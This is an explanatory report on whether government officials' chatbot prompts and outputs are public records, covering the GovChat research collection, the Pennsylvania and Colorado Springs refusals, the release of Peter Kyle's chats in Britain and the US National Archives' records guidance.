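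Other records, such as a marked-up draft, a lawyer's email or a note from the water department, could settle the question for a particular ordinance by showing that someone had looked at the text. A requester could ask for those separately. The institute recommends that a reviewer make at least one documented edit, comment or sign-off before anyone approves an AI draft. Requiring an edit seems a poor test because a careful reader may find nothing to change. Someone can also make a small edit without reading carefully, as when Bellingham's staff added four words to the reply about snow. A sign-off at least records the reviewer's name.

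### How typical is Kingsland?

More than 40% of US public sector employees said they had used AI at work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024, according to a Gallup survey cited by Transformer. That figure covers everything from fixing a spreadsheet to writing a law, and officials rarely volunteer that they have used AI to write laws. Porto Alegre, in Brazil, enacted one of the first known AI-written ordinances in 2023. In 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's use of Claude on language for the annual US defense bill came out by accident when some of the chatbot's advice ended up in the public record, according to Wilkins.

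The broadest evidence from actual chats is *GovChat*, a research collection that includes the Washington logs and was presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Its researchers used press releases and public records requests to catalogue chatbot deployments by 53 federal agencies, all 50 states and 77 local governments. Their requests for logs produced 3,216 chat threads from 2023 to 2026, which are roughly what this reference calls sessions. The threads come from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota, and none come from a federal agency.

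The researchers classified the threads by purpose. Policy analysis accounts for 651 threads (20.2%), contracting for 508 (15.8%), and public outreach for 319 (9.9%, though the abstract says 9%). Officials also used chatbots for ordinary office work such as drafting emails. Contracting is common enough in the logs that Bellingham's use of a chatbot in contracting for billing software looks normal, even if few officials ask one to exclude a bidder.

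The researchers also found misstatements of law and cases in which officials delegated "value-laden judgment" to the chatbot. In Kingsland, ChatGPT wrote the noise standards, and deciding how loud a data center may be at night is arguably a judgment of that kind.

In these threads, 19% of the legal citations that chatbots generated were wrong, a serious rate for anyone who pastes output into a legal document. If errors were independent, a draft with five citations would have about a 65% chance of containing at least one bad one (1 − 0.81⁵). The real chance is likely lower because errors probably cluster in particular sessions.

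The 19% applies to chatbot outputs, however, and staff catch some errors before they reach a final document, as Sanford found in Everett. The figure also covers more than two years of chats, during which vendors replaced their models several times. It is therefore a poor measure of how often a current model gets a citation wrong, though it better reflects what officials saw when they made the decisions now on file. Spell's free account, for instance, gave him a limited choice of models, and OpenAI usually reserves its most advanced reasoning models for paying customers.

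### Who is missing from the collection

*GovChat* can include a chat only if someone kept it, a records officer or the employee found it, and the government released it. Each step probably changes the mix of chats in the collection. As with the Washington logs, chats that employees deleted or never saved are missing. Governments that refuse to release chats are not represented at all. Kentucky, where the attorney general upheld Louisville's refusal, is not among the five states in the collection.

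Deletions probably make government use of chatbots look better than it is, but some of the bias is in the opposite direction. Journalists and researchers tend to ask for chats about important decisions, as Hsieh did, and a request worded like his would return a lot of policy work and few spreadsheets. The 20.2% for policy analysis is therefore a share of the released threads, not of all government chatbot use or of officials who use chatbots for policy.

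Counting threads also gives heavy users more weight. Spell's export, which runs to September 2026, came too late for the collection, but it has about 61% as many threads. If the researchers added it, one man in a city of 20,000 would supply 38% of all the threads, and the percentages would shift toward his uses of ChatGPT.

The researchers also compare officials' prompts with those in existing public chat collections, which are not random samples either. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses several of these collections, describes their origins. WildChat holds conversations from people who used free chatbots after consenting to the collection and possible release of what they typed. LMSYS-Chat comes from a demonstration site and a model-comparison site in 2023, and ShareChat comes from links that users chose to share. City employees doing their jobs would write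 different prompts from people trying out a free demonstration even if government work were not distinctive, so part of the contrast probably reflects who is in each collection. Officials may also have been more candid than WildChat's users, since most officials presumably did not expect anyone to publish their chats.

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, a pilot study from July 2026, tests documents that governments already publish for signs of AI-written text. This method can be used even when officials have deleted their chats or governments have refused to release them. It might well have flagged Kingsland's data center ordinance, but it could not have recovered the prompts or shown that Spell started from DeKalb County's proposal.

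## Pennsylvania and Colorado Springs withhold officials' chats

*GovChat* includes no chats from Pennsylvania or Colorado either. Reporters in both states have asked for officials' chats and received almost nothing, because the governments they asked consider the chats exempt.

### WITF's request

In 2025 WITF, a public radio station in central Pennsylvania, asked more than two dozen state agencies for their employees' ChatGPT logs. According to WPSU, which carried the station's report, Governor Josh Shapiro's office refused, arguing that the chats were notes and working papers solely for an employee's "own personal use" and that they were "internal, predecisional deliberations".

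The state had supplied the accounts through a ChatGPT Enterprise pilot that ran from March 2024 to March 2025, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Administration's *Empowering Pennsylvania’s Workforce with Generative AI* (2025). Shapiro's office said licenses for roughly 300 employees cost more than $7,500 a month. An employer can usually export the logs of such accounts itself, whereas Bellingham and Everett had to ask their staff to export them. The dispute was therefore about exemptions, not whether the state could retrieve the chats.

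### The ruling on notes and working papers

WITF appealed to the Office of Open Records, an independent state agency that reviews refusals. In February 2026 it largely sided with the governor's office. The Pennsylvania Office of Open Records' *Todd Shepherd and Broad and Liberty v. Pennsylvania Office of the Governor* (2026), an April decision about recordings of Shapiro's press interviews, summarizes the WITF ruling and sets out the tests for this exemption:

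1. The law presumes that a state agency's records are public, so the agency must prove that an exemption more likely than not applies.
2. "Personal" does not mean private. The exemption covers papers that employees keep for their own use in doing public work, such as telephone message slips, if the papers have no official purpose and stay inside the office.
3. A statement made under penalty of perjury can be enough evidence, and the appeals officer should accept it as true unless something suggests bad faith.
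4. Appeals officers must read the exemption narrowly.

The ChatGPT histories qualified because they recorded employees' "personal unformalized thoughts and approaches". The office said it had relied on the facts and evidence in WITF's case, given the "rapidly evolving nature of AI", so another requester could win on different facts. Melissa Melewsky, media law counsel for the Pennsylvania NewsMedia Association, told WITF that every chat is "presumptively public" until an agency proves otherwise.

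The April summary mentions only the notes exemption. The office often stops once it finds one sufficient ground, so it may not have decided whether a chat can count as deliberation.

The burden of proof is lighter in practice than it sounds, because a requester who has not seen the chats can rarely show that a sworn description of them is wrong, let alone that the agency acted in bad faith. But the office doesn't accept every such description. In the April case, the governor's records officer swore that the metadata of the interview recordings, such as their dates and lengths, served no official purpose. The office ordered the metadata released anyway, though it let the governor's office withhold the transcripts on privacy grounds. A month earlier, it had rejected sworn statements about Shapiro's browser history as conclusory, according to Bucks Independence's *Shapiro’s office doubles down*.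 Shapiro then personally confirmed that he had never browsed the internet on a state device. When the outlet asked the office to check whether this satisfied its ruling, the office's chief counsel replied that it had no jurisdiction.

The reasoning in the metadata decision might also require Pennsylvania to release the audit trail of a ChatGPT account, even if the text of the chats is exempt. The audit trail would show which employees used the chatbot and when. The request would need to name a subject, though, because the office rejected a request for a year of voicemail metadata that named no subject and covered more than 100 accounts and devices.

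Either side had 30 days to appeal the WITF ruling to the Commonwealth Court. WPSU's report, published the same month as the ruling, does not mention an appeal. In *Shepherd v. Pennsylvania Office of the Governor* (Wojcik, 2025), three of the court's judges partly reversed an earlier decision by the Office of Open Records on other records that the governor's office had withheld. According to Broad + Liberty, the news outlet that brought the case, the judge analyzed many of the emails and found that the governor's office had wrongly claimed deliberative privilege for some of them. A judge who reviewed the ChatGPT logs the same way might well find that some were notes and others were not.

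### The chat about housing

WITF did receive one chat. An unnamed employee had asked ChatGPT to summarize an article on land use by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. According to the summary, the article recommended allowing more multi-family housing, requiring less parking and permitting accessory dwelling units (small second homes on a lot). The summary also described a program to reward local governments for reform in "high-opportunity areas". The employee asked whether other states had succeeded with this, and ChatGPT wrote a glowing account of California, Oregon and Washington.

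Shapiro's Housing Action Plan, released shortly before WITF's report, blames "restrictive zoning, excessive parking mandates, and lengthy permit approval processes" for limiting construction. The administration replied that the plan did not have to disclose any use of AI because the summary "did not meaningfully influence decision-making or determine the content" of the plan.

The overlap is weak evidence against that reply because the plan and the chat share ideas that housing advocates commonly promote. The plan's writers could have taken them from the think tank's article or dozens of others. In Bellingham, by contrast, whole sentences of ChatGPT's output appeared in the mayor's letter. The date of the Pennsylvania chat is also uncertain. WPSU places it in the pilot, but the model it names, ChatGPT 5.2, came out after the pilot ended. If the chat took place in the last weeks of work on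 the plan, it could hardly have shaped the main proposals.

Still, the administration's answer doesn't quite match its own policy, which requires disclosure even if AI generated only "a portion of the content", whether or not that portion influenced a decision. If ChatGPT wrote none of the plan, the administration complied. The best way to check would be to read other employees' chats about the plan, if there were any, but the state can now probably withhold them.

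### The Colorado Springs mayor's chats

Colorado Springs refused to give a local television station the mayor's exchanges with AI chatbots. According to Steve Zansberg's article in *Communications Lawyer*, an American Bar Association magazine, the city cited two exemptions in Colorado's Open Records Act, one for "work product assembled for the benefit of elected officials" and one for deliberative material. The US housing department has made a similar claim about deliberative material under federal law. The Texas Department of Transportation, however, released many staff conversations with ChatGPT in 2025.

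The station did not have to explain why it wanted the records. In a 1998 decision involving the same city, Colorado's Supreme Court held that a requester's purpose "is not relevant", according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Guide to Colorado’s Open Records and Open Meetings Laws*.

Colorado's work product exemption protects what someone assembles for an elected official, while Pennsylvania's exemption for notes protects what employees keep for themselves. If an aide uses ChatGPT to write a briefing and sends it to the mayor, the chat behind it fits Colorado's wording fairly well but fits Pennsylvania's poorly, since the aide was working for someone else. Colorado's wording is harder to apply to the mayor's own chats. One could say that the chatbot assembled the outputs for the mayor's benefit, but the mayor typed the prompts. For the prompts, the city's deliberative claim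 is probably stronger than its work product claim.

### Candor and misleading drafts

The best argument for withholding chats is that officials think better in private. Brummett explains that the exemption for preliminary notes exists to encourage frank discussion, and that releasing early thoughts could stifle contrary opinions. Officials can ask a chatbot questions they would be embarrassed to ask colleagues, such as what a zoning variance is. A careful official might ask it to attack a plan that the official supports. If reporters could read every exchange, some officials would stop asking, and others would move to consumer accounts that the agency cannot search.

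Early drafts can also mislead. A reader who sees only the log may mistake arguments that the official requested and then rejected for the official's views. For instance, the Kingsland city manager's prompt about rewording an email was easy to mistake for an admission. The Kentucky Attorney General reasoned that any idea an agency adopts appears in the final document, which the public can read.

These arguments apply better to prompts than to outputs. The prospect of disclosure doesn't change what a chatbot writes, so outputs need no protection for their own sake. But outputs often restate the prompt, so releasing them alone would reveal much of what the official typed. The agency would have to redact some outputs as well.

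There is little evidence on how much disclosure discourages officials from using chatbots. Seattle allowed all its employees to use Copilot in 2026, after releasing ChatGPT logs, and Bellingham's mayor now makes sure to log in so that her chats are saved. Publicity did not stop either city from using chatbots. It may have made their employees' prompts more guarded, but nobody seems to have measured that.

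The claim that drafts mislead people is a better reason to release more records than to release fewer. Anyone who reads the chat beside the final document can see which suggestions the official rejected, and the official can explain the rest. The argument that secrecy protects candor also weakens once the decision is final, which is why Washington's exemption ends at that point.

### Zansberg's case for disclosure

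Zansberg expects chats about official functions to count as public records and says the government must prove any exemption. He also argues that the prompt, the training data and the model's programming together determine a chatbot's response, so the public is entitled to know all three, just as it is entitled to know who contributed to a policy.

His comparison with human advisers supports disclosing which model an official used, but it doesn't establish the right to the conversation that he wants it to support. The public may know who advised a governor without being able to read the advice, because an exemption for deliberation can protect a memo while leaving its author's name public. Pennsylvania's policy already requires officials to disclose the model they used for published content.

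The demand for training data and programming faces a different obstacle. Access laws mostly cover what an agency has or controls, and agencies that buy access to ChatGPT do not normally receive its training data or programming from OpenAI. Prompts and outputs are much easier to obtain.

His stronger argument is that a chatbot can shape a decision through what it includes and omits. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* makes the same point about officials who ask for a summary of a complex policy area. Someone who reads only the Housing Action Plan cannot tell whether its writers heard about any drawbacks of the West Coast reforms. The released chat shows that one employee asked whether those reforms had worked and got a very favorable answer. That is useful for the public to know even if the answer changed nothing, as the administration maintains.

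### Personal notes on a vendor's machines

WITF's case also raises the question of whether text stored by OpenAI can be for an employee's "personal use". Pennsylvania's test requires that notes stay inside the office, but a prompt immediately goes to a vendor. The governor's office defended its interview recordings partly by swearing that they stayed on individual employees' devices and nobody uploaded them to a shared database. It would be harder to swear to that about ChatGPT Enterprise, where an administrator can usually export everyone's sessions.

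Even so, a vendor's storage of a chat is a weak reason to disclose it. Agencies also keep email and calendars on vendors' machines, and a private reminder does not become an official document because Microsoft stores it. Whether another person read the chat or relied on it matters more.

The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* offers requesters a better argument. It concludes that North Carolina's records law covers both prompts and outputs, because employees "make" the former and "receive" the latter in the course of public business. If employees receive outputs, then an output resembles a consultant's letter more than a note. The National Archives is more cautious about federal records, advising that an agency has not necessarily received text that is merely stored on a vendor's platform.

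Length and purpose are also reasons not to treat every chat as a note. In its April decision, the Office of Open Records described a note as typically "condensed, informal or brief". Many prompts fit that description, but a five-page policy that ChatGPT wrote in response to one hardly does. Such a policy is closer to a working paper, which the office, relying on a dictionary, said includes a tentative statement prepared as a basis for discussion. But an employee who circulates the policy for discussion is no longer using it solely for personal purposes.

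The state also bought ChatGPT to improve official work, and the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (2025) reported that employees who volunteered for the pilot saw improvements in their work product. This makes it harder to argue that their chats had no official purpose. However, the state also buys notepads for official work, and the exemption still covers the notes people write on them.

### Deliberating with a machine

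Whether chats count as internal deliberation depends on whether the chatbot is seen as a participant or a tool. If it is a participant, the exchange isn't obviously internal, because the chatbot belongs to an outside company. If it is a tool, the official is deliberating alone, and the exemption has to cover a person's private reasoning as well as discussion among colleagues.

Agencies will probably do better with the second view, since an official's reasoning toward a decision can be as tentative as a conversation about it. But under this view, they have little reason to withhold outputs that reveal nothing about the official's thinking. The first answer in the housing chat summarizes a published article and contains no one's deliberation. The employee's follow-up question is closer to deliberation because it shows what the employee wanted to know before going further.

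The two grounds for refusal are also in tension, because a personal note must have no official purpose, while a deliberative chat must have played some part in an official decision. An agency may argue both in case one fails, but a single chat will rarely meet both tests easily.

### Rules that AI may only draft

Pennsylvania allows employees to use generative AI only for drafts that a person reviews before publication. Louisville won with a similar rule, and Shapiro's office described its employees' chats as "research and initial drafting". If such a rule were enough to exempt chats, an agency could withhold nearly all of them with a one-sentence policy. The exemptions for notes and drafts are already among those Pennsylvania agencies cite most often, according to WPSU (2026), and Melewsky considers them too broad.

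A rule like this probably shouldn't be enough to justify withholding chats. Brummett, who advises agencies to write such rules, thinks a policy alone is unlikely to decide a case, though it could count as evidence. As in Louisville, the rule describes how employees should use the chatbot, not what they did with a particular output. Melewsky is correct that a policy or press release remains public even if AI helped create it, but readers would see only the finished document, not the prompt.

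Philip Hensley-Robin, who directs the advocacy group Common Cause Pennsylvania, told WITF that it is unclear whether the administration follows its own disclosure policy. It is also unclear whether employees follow the rule on review, and an agency that relies on that rule to withhold its logs is withholding the best evidence of whether they do. An appeals officer could check by privately comparing a sample of the chats with the resulting documents, and could order the release of any output that an employee had sent unchanged.

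## A British minister's prompts and the regulator's guidance that followed

In March 2025 the British government released chats by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, to Chris Stokel-Walker, a journalist working for *New Scientist*. The government did not argue, as Pennsylvania and Colorado Springs did, that the chats were notes or deliberation. Stokel-Walker received seven prompts after making two requests over eight weeks.

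### The interview and the first refusal

Kyle had talked openly about using ChatGPT. Villegas (2025) reports in *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* that he told The Times in 2024 he had asked it to explain quantum mechanics. In January 2025 he told the website PoliticsHome that he often used it to understand where an innovation came from and who had developed it. The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* quotes him as calling ChatGPT "a very good tutor".

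On January 14, Stokel-Walker cited that interview in a request to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He asked for Kyle's full ChatGPT history in the format OpenAI uses for user exports. He argued that the history was government data, even if Kyle owned the account, because Kyle had said he used ChatGPT in his job.

DSIT refused the request on February 11. Under the UK FOIA, a central government department can refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, which the rules equate to 24 hours of work. DSIT's *Response* (2025) explains that an export contains a web page with the chats, a data file with metadata about them, and any attachments. DSIT estimated that making the data file readable and separating Kyle's official chats from his personal ones would exceed the limit. It had to separate them because an authority "holds" only information connected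 with its own business.

DSIT then said it could accept a request for a plain text copy of the prompts and responses Kyle had made as secretary of state, which it could take from the web page within the limit. Stokel-Walker sent the new request the same day. *What's been advising government on 'AI' policy?*, from the London Freelance Branch of a journalists' union, attributes his success to asking only for official queries. The change of format probably mattered more, since DSIT had to sort official chats from personal ones under either wording. Dropping the data file saved work but meant giving up the metadata.

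The refusal is still useful to later requesters because DSIT accepted that Kyle held his official chats on the department's behalf, and it did not claim that using a personal account would prevent people from requesting them.

### Seven prompts

On March 11 DSIT released seven prompts with ChatGPT's answers. Kyle gave his job title and asked which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, then which of those had the most listeners. He asked why small and medium-sized businesses in the UK were so slow to adopt AI. He also asked twice what digital inclusion was, and asked for simple explanations of antimatter and "quantum".

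The question about small businesses is the closest to policymaking. ChatGPT listed ten obstacles, including cost and a lack of government support, and suggested grants, subsidies and training. The London Freelance Branch wondered whether Kyle should have declared a conflict of interest in asking ChatGPT how to expand the use of ChatGPT. That concern seems overstated, because Kyle asked why adoption was slow and the answer was a basic list that promoted no particular product.

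A government spokesperson said that Kyle's use of AI did not replace the comprehensive advice he received from officials. The release can't be used to confirm or refute this. It does not identify the model, and it has no dates, so nobody can tell whether a chat came before a speech or a policy.

No one outside the government could check which chats DSIT had classed as personal. Kyle said he used ChatGPT often, but there are only seven prompts. He also said he used it to learn about the people and organizations behind an innovation, but none of the seven is about that. He may have deleted those chats or had them before he became a minister, or DSIT may have classed them as personal.

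Seattle's police released employees' ChatGPT sessions in 2023, before *New Scientist* requested Peter Kyle's. *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* (Willison, 2025) quotes the magazine's description of its request as what was believed to be a "world-first test" of whether access laws cover chatbot interactions. Kyle may well have been the first national minister whose chats became public this way.

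### Message or search query?

The release started an argument about what a prompt most resembles. Shaw (2025), in *You can FOI [Freedom of Information] ChatGPT now*, asked whether AI-generated content should face the same scrutiny as emails and messages or be treated like private search engine queries. British requesters had often obtained official emails and messages. According to The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*, they had generally failed to get search histories because of a ruling, which the magazine does not name, that a search does not produce new information. The magazine finds the distinction confusing, since Google also assembles a custom page of results for every search.

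The case for treating prompts as messages relies on a comparison with WhatsApp. In an article reposted on johansen.se as *Why a journalist could obtain a minister's ChatGPT prompts*, Tom Felle points to the WhatsApp messages of Boris Johnson and other senior figures that came out through Britain's COVID-19 inquiry. He argues that the public has a right to see government work wherever officials do it. The example is weaker than it looks, because the inquiry could legally compel evidence and an FOI requester cannot. But his principle is sound, because British access law covers work messages on private platforms.

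Kyle's prompts fit both comparisons. He could have typed "What does digital inclusion mean?" into Google and received much the same answer. The exchange about podcasts reads more like an email to an aide, because he explains who he is, asks for advice, and follows up with a question about "those" that makes sense only to someone who has seen the first answer.

The resemblance shouldn't decide the matter, though. The UK FOIA does not require recorded information to be new. The more important difference is that a chat log contains the answer, while a browser history usually shows only what someone searched for or which pages they opened. If a department holds a minister's work searches, it is hard to see why the act would not cover them as well. *Belenski* had already reached that result for internet logs in Washington State.

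### What happened to later requests

One department's decision to disclose does not bind anyone, including that department, though several commentators called the release a precedent. On April 10, 2025, DSIT published seven replies to further requests about chatbots or the *New Scientist* story. None contained a chat that was not already public.

One requester asked for the prompts that four junior ministers had entered into ChatGPT or any other generative AI in their official roles, and the answers they received. DSIT confirmed that it held the information but refused the request as vexatious. Under British law, an authority can call a request vexatious, even one made in good faith, if answering it would place a "grossly oppressive burden" on its staff. DSIT said its searches had returned a large volume of data with potentially exempt material scattered through it.

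That is hard to reconcile with another reply, in which DSIT said that ministers other than Kyle had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. The four ministers might have used other chatbots, such as Copilot, but a copying error seems at least as likely. When DSIT refused the request about the four ministers, it complained of material unrelated to Kyle's ChatGPT history, though the requester had not mentioned that history. It also suggested asking for emails with a particular subject line. DSIT used nearly identical text to refuse a request for its internal emails and Teams messages about the *New Scientist* story, and there the text makes sense. If staff pasted it from one letter into the other, DSIT may never have assessed how much work the request for the ministers' chats would involve.

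The broadest request was for UK ministers' exchanges with any chatbot, along with policies, emails and briefings about their use of AI. DSIT refused on cost grounds, saying it would need more than 24 hours of work just to confirm whether it held the information. It suggested narrowing the request to a named chatbot, a minister and a range of dates, but warned that this might fail too. The reply is dated May 10, a month after DSIT published it, so one of the dates is probably wrong. DSIT also refused a request for its own staff's chatbot conversations.

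In another reply, DSIT said it held no ChatGPT conversations that ministers had conducted through government email accounts between December 1, 2024, and March 17, 2025. Unless all seven of Kyle's prompts were written before that period, he had probably used a consumer account registered to a personal address.

### Scotland and Wales

In June 2025 someone used Scotland's own freedom of information act to request any exchanges since January between chatbots and special advisers, the political appointees who assist ministers. The Scottish Government had none, according to its *Special Advisers and ChatGPT documentation* (2025), because the advisers "have confirmed they do not use AI for Government business." It gave the same answer about ministers on the same day.

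It could check such statements only in part. The Scottish Government had explained in April that it logs attempts to reach AI websites from its systems but not what people type there or what comes back. When another requester asked for a review, officials checked the logs and found that ministers had made no attempts to reach ChatGPT from government devices since the start of 2024, according to the Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* (2025).

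But the government keeps those access logs for only six months. In April 2025 they could have reached back to about October 2024, so they provided no evidence about most of the period the request covered. They also exclude personal phones, and this search covered only ChatGPT, so the public has only the ministers' word about any use outside these limits.

The Welsh Government gave even less detail. In *ATISN 24669* (2025), it answered a request for its ministers' ChatGPT records from January 2024 to April 2025 with a single sentence saying it held no information.

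### No ruling on chat logs

A requester who doubts an answer under the UK FOIA can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal. Neither seems to have ruled yet on whether an authority must release a chat log. The closest decision is the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (December 2025). The Home Office had told a requester that it held no information about use of ChatGPT, and the Commissioner accepted this on the balance of probabilities.

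A tribunal case about a council's webpage on potholes shows how hard such an answer is to overturn. A man named Cawthorne believed that his council must hold more correspondence about a change to the page. Solicitors Journal's *Tribunal upholds ICO decision in Cawthorne v Information Commissioner pothole webpage dispute* reports that the test is what an authority recorded and kept, not what it should have recorded and kept. A requester could therefore lose even after proving that a minister should have saved a chat.

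Requesters have had more success when an authority refused to confirm or deny that it held information. HMRC, the British tax authority, refused to do so about its use of generative AI, after taxpayers had received letters with American spellings and inconsistent reasoning. The tribunal ordered it to confirm whether it held the information, and then to disclose it or claim another exemption, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*. The tribunal gave considerable weight to the argument that government use of AI in core tax work raises serious questions of transparency. The case was not about chat logs, but a department that refused to say whether its ministers had used a chatbot could expect to face the same argument.

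### The Commissioner's 2026 guidance

The ICO published guidance on AI and FOI requests on May 6, 2026, mainly in response to members of the public using AI to write their requests. According to the ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), authorities were receiving more of these requests, some of which misquoted the law. An ICO official told Local Government Lawyer that the guidance does not change the law or create new requirements.

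The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* briefly covers officials' own use of AI near the end. Under this guidance, the prompts staff write for work and the material they generate with AI are subject to the UK FOIA. If the tool keeps past conversations, those count as recorded information, and an authority that receives a request covering them must search the tool. For the ICO, then, FOIA applies to a prompt if the text exists and the authority holds it, regardless of whether the prompt is more like an email or a search.

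The ICO also says that authorities can't withhold information because it is inaccurate. If an authority doubts what a chatbot wrote and no exemption applies, it should release the text and explain the doubt to the requester. If Everett had been a British city, it would have had to release the text in which ChatGPT made up a state law, with a note that no such law exists.

None of this guarantees release, because the UK FOIA has an exemption for the formulation of government policy. DSIT did not claim it for Kyle's question about small businesses, but another department might have done so for a similar question.

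### Keeping chats, personal accounts and cost

The ICO tells authorities to move official information generated with AI into a corporate records system and give it a suitable retention period. But it does not explain which chats are worth moving, a question that archives in the United States and Australia address more directly. It also does not tell authorities to choose tools that keep conversations, or to stop staff from using temporary chats.

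It is also unclear whether staff should move the prompts along with the outputs. "Information generated" could easily be read to mean only the output. An authority that filed only the outputs would repeat the problem with the printed emails in *Armstrong*.

Consumer accounts are even harder to search, because a department needs the minister's help. When it is unclear whether an authority holds AI-generated information, the ICO refers staff to its general guidance on that question. Kyle's case suggests that information in such an account can be obtained under existing law when the minister cooperates. If a minister says the account contains nothing relevant, the department can do little to check, and after the Home Office decision a requester has little reason to expect the ICO to go further.

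The cost limit may stop more requests than any exemption, but the ICO checks how public bodies apply it. In a case described in eCase's *Under the microscope* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions claimed that finding out whether it held some information would cost too much. The ICO found that the department had counted management sign-off and preparing summaries, when only the time spent locating the information counts for that purpose. On that reasoning, DSIT would struggle to show that asking a handful of ministers whether they had used a chatbot would take 24 hours. It could more easily defend its refusal of the broadest request, which also covered emails and briefings. A requester who wants chatbot conversations is therefore better off requesting only those.

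Reading the chats takes longer than finding them. The law firm Ashurst describes a case in which the Cabinet Office estimated that it would need 43 hours to review 3,568 emails, and the ICO upheld its refusal of the request. At that rate, about 43 seconds an email, the 24-hour limit would allow roughly 1,990 chats, slightly more than the 1,974 sessions in the Kingsland city manager's history. But many sessions are longer than an email, so reviewing a minister's whole history could well exceed the limit if the minister used ChatGPT as heavily as the city manager and mixed personal chats with official ones.

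The requester in the Cabinet Office case appealed, suggesting that AI tools could find the information more efficiently. The ICO's guidance lists identifying relevant information as one way AI could help authorities, but it does not require them to try using AI before refusing a request on cost.

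## The US National Archives decides which AI materials must be kept

British authorities have to file official AI material, but the ICO has not told them which chats are worth filing. On August 21, 2026, William Fischer, the US government's acting chief records officer, sent federal agencies more detailed advice in memo AC 11.2026, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (Fischer, 2026). Its main point is that using AI does not by itself create a federal record. The material's status depends on circumstances such as whether officials relied on it for a decision or sent it to colleagues.

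The classification matters because an agency needs an approved retention schedule to destroy a record but can delete a non-record without approval. The memo leaves each agency with "principal responsibility" for classifying its own material.

The memo excludes only the commercial AI software itself from federal records, so what an official types into it can still be a record. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* read this exclusion too broadly when it reported that uses of commercial programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini are likely not records.

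### Made, received and preserved

The National Archives explains how each term in the Federal Records Act's definition of a record applies to AI.

An agency has "made" information when its employees or contractors create or record it as part of their official duties. This includes prompts that officials type at work. The memo adds that employees often make records when they share what they create, but under the statute, information can count as "made" without being shared.

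Outputs are harder to classify, because the agency has to have made or "received" them. The National Archives advises that an agency has not necessarily received text that merely sits on a vendor's platform, unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes. The binding regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009), define receiving more broadly, as accepting or collecting material in the course of official duties, however it arrives. Under that definition, an official who reads an answer on a screen and acts on it has arguably received it.

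"Preserved" means the agency files or stores the material systematically. The memo's example is an agency that requires its FOIA staff to keep any prompts they use to search for records, in case the agency later has to describe the search to a court.

Material is "appropriate for preservation" if the agency should keep it, even if no policy covers it. This is the most important term for chats that nobody has filed, because it applies whether or not the agency kept them.

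### Likely records and likely non-records

The memo lists six circumstances that help to decide whether material is a record:

- the agency used it in official business
- the agency relied on it in making a decision
- someone circulated it
- the agency integrated it into its systems
- the agency controlled it
- the agency has to keep it to meet business or legal obligations

The memo gives the six no weights, and it does not specify how many are enough. Its lists of examples are more useful.

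| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system, and either circulated or used for an official purpose beyond personal convenience | Kept only to refresh the employee's memory |
| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Never acted on, such as unused research |
| Meeting notes | Circulated, or serving as the official account of the meeting | Kept for the user's own recollection |
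| Audit trails | Captured by the agency and used in its business, such as an investigation | Kept for an employee's convenience, or never acted on |
| Software | Written by or for the agency, or a commercial product that it significantly modified | Ordinary commercial products |
| Data | Copies of agency records used to train AI | Data the government doesn't own, such as a purchased set that it must return |

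Documents about buying and running an AI system are also likely records. The National Archives uses "audit trail" for a log that includes the text of queries and results, so its advice on audit trails covers what this reference calls chat logs.

Two scenarios illustrate the lists. In the first, an employee asks a chatbot preliminary questions for a white paper and leaves the audit trail on in case she needs the answers again. She changes her topic, never uses the answers and shows them to nobody, so they are likely non-records. In the second, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. Its security department suspects one employee of misusing resources, captures that person's log for a certain period and investigates. The captured log is now a record and belongs in the investigation's case file.

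Both scenarios are fairly easy to decide. The harder and probably more common case is when an employee uses an AI output in real work and files only the finished document.

### General Records Schedule 5.2

Many chats that count as records will still be kept only briefly. The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) lets all agencies destroy two kinds of short-lived record without writing their own schedules.

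Item 010 covers transitory records, which an agency needs only for a short time, generally less than 180 days. Staff may destroy them once the agency no longer needs them, or according to a time limit or business rule the agency set in advance. The 180-day figure describes how long such records are typically useful and is not a minimum retention period.

Item 020 covers intermediary records, which exist only to create a later record. Staff may destroy them once the final record is created or updated and the agency no longer needs them for business.

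Neither item covers a record that the agency needs for legal or financial reasons, or to make a decision, assess it or show how officials reached it. The AI memo's summary of both items omits this condition about decisions. It also omits "whichever is later", so it seems to allow staff to destroy an intermediary record as soon as the next record exists. An employee who read only the memo could delete a chat too early. The schedule, not the memo, authorizes destruction, so its wording should prevail.

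The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) gives examples written before most officials used chatbots. Intermediary records include database queries run to write a report, and drafts without significant changes or annotations. They don't include an early version whose comments show decision-making that the final version does not capture.

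For records that are neither transitory nor intermediary, the schedule depends on the type of finished product. An email that an official writes with AI follows the schedule for email, and a final report follows the schedule for reports. The general schedules do not yet cover agencies' AI policies or data kept solely to train AI, so an agency can't destroy those records until it has an approved schedule for them.

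### An analyst's briefing

Suppose an analyst at a federal agency asks a chatbot for ways to reduce a backlog of permit applications and gets three answers. The analyst discards two, pastes the third into a briefing and sends the briefing to several managers. The agency's audit trail captures the whole session.

| Item | Likely status | When staff may destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| The circulated briefing | Record | When the schedule for such briefings allows, which may be years later or never |
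| The prompt | Probably an intermediary record | Once the briefing is final and the agency no longer needs the prompt |
| The third answer | Intermediary record, if the briefing reproduces it | Once the briefing is final and the agency no longer needs the answer |
| The two discarded answers | Probably non-records | At any time |
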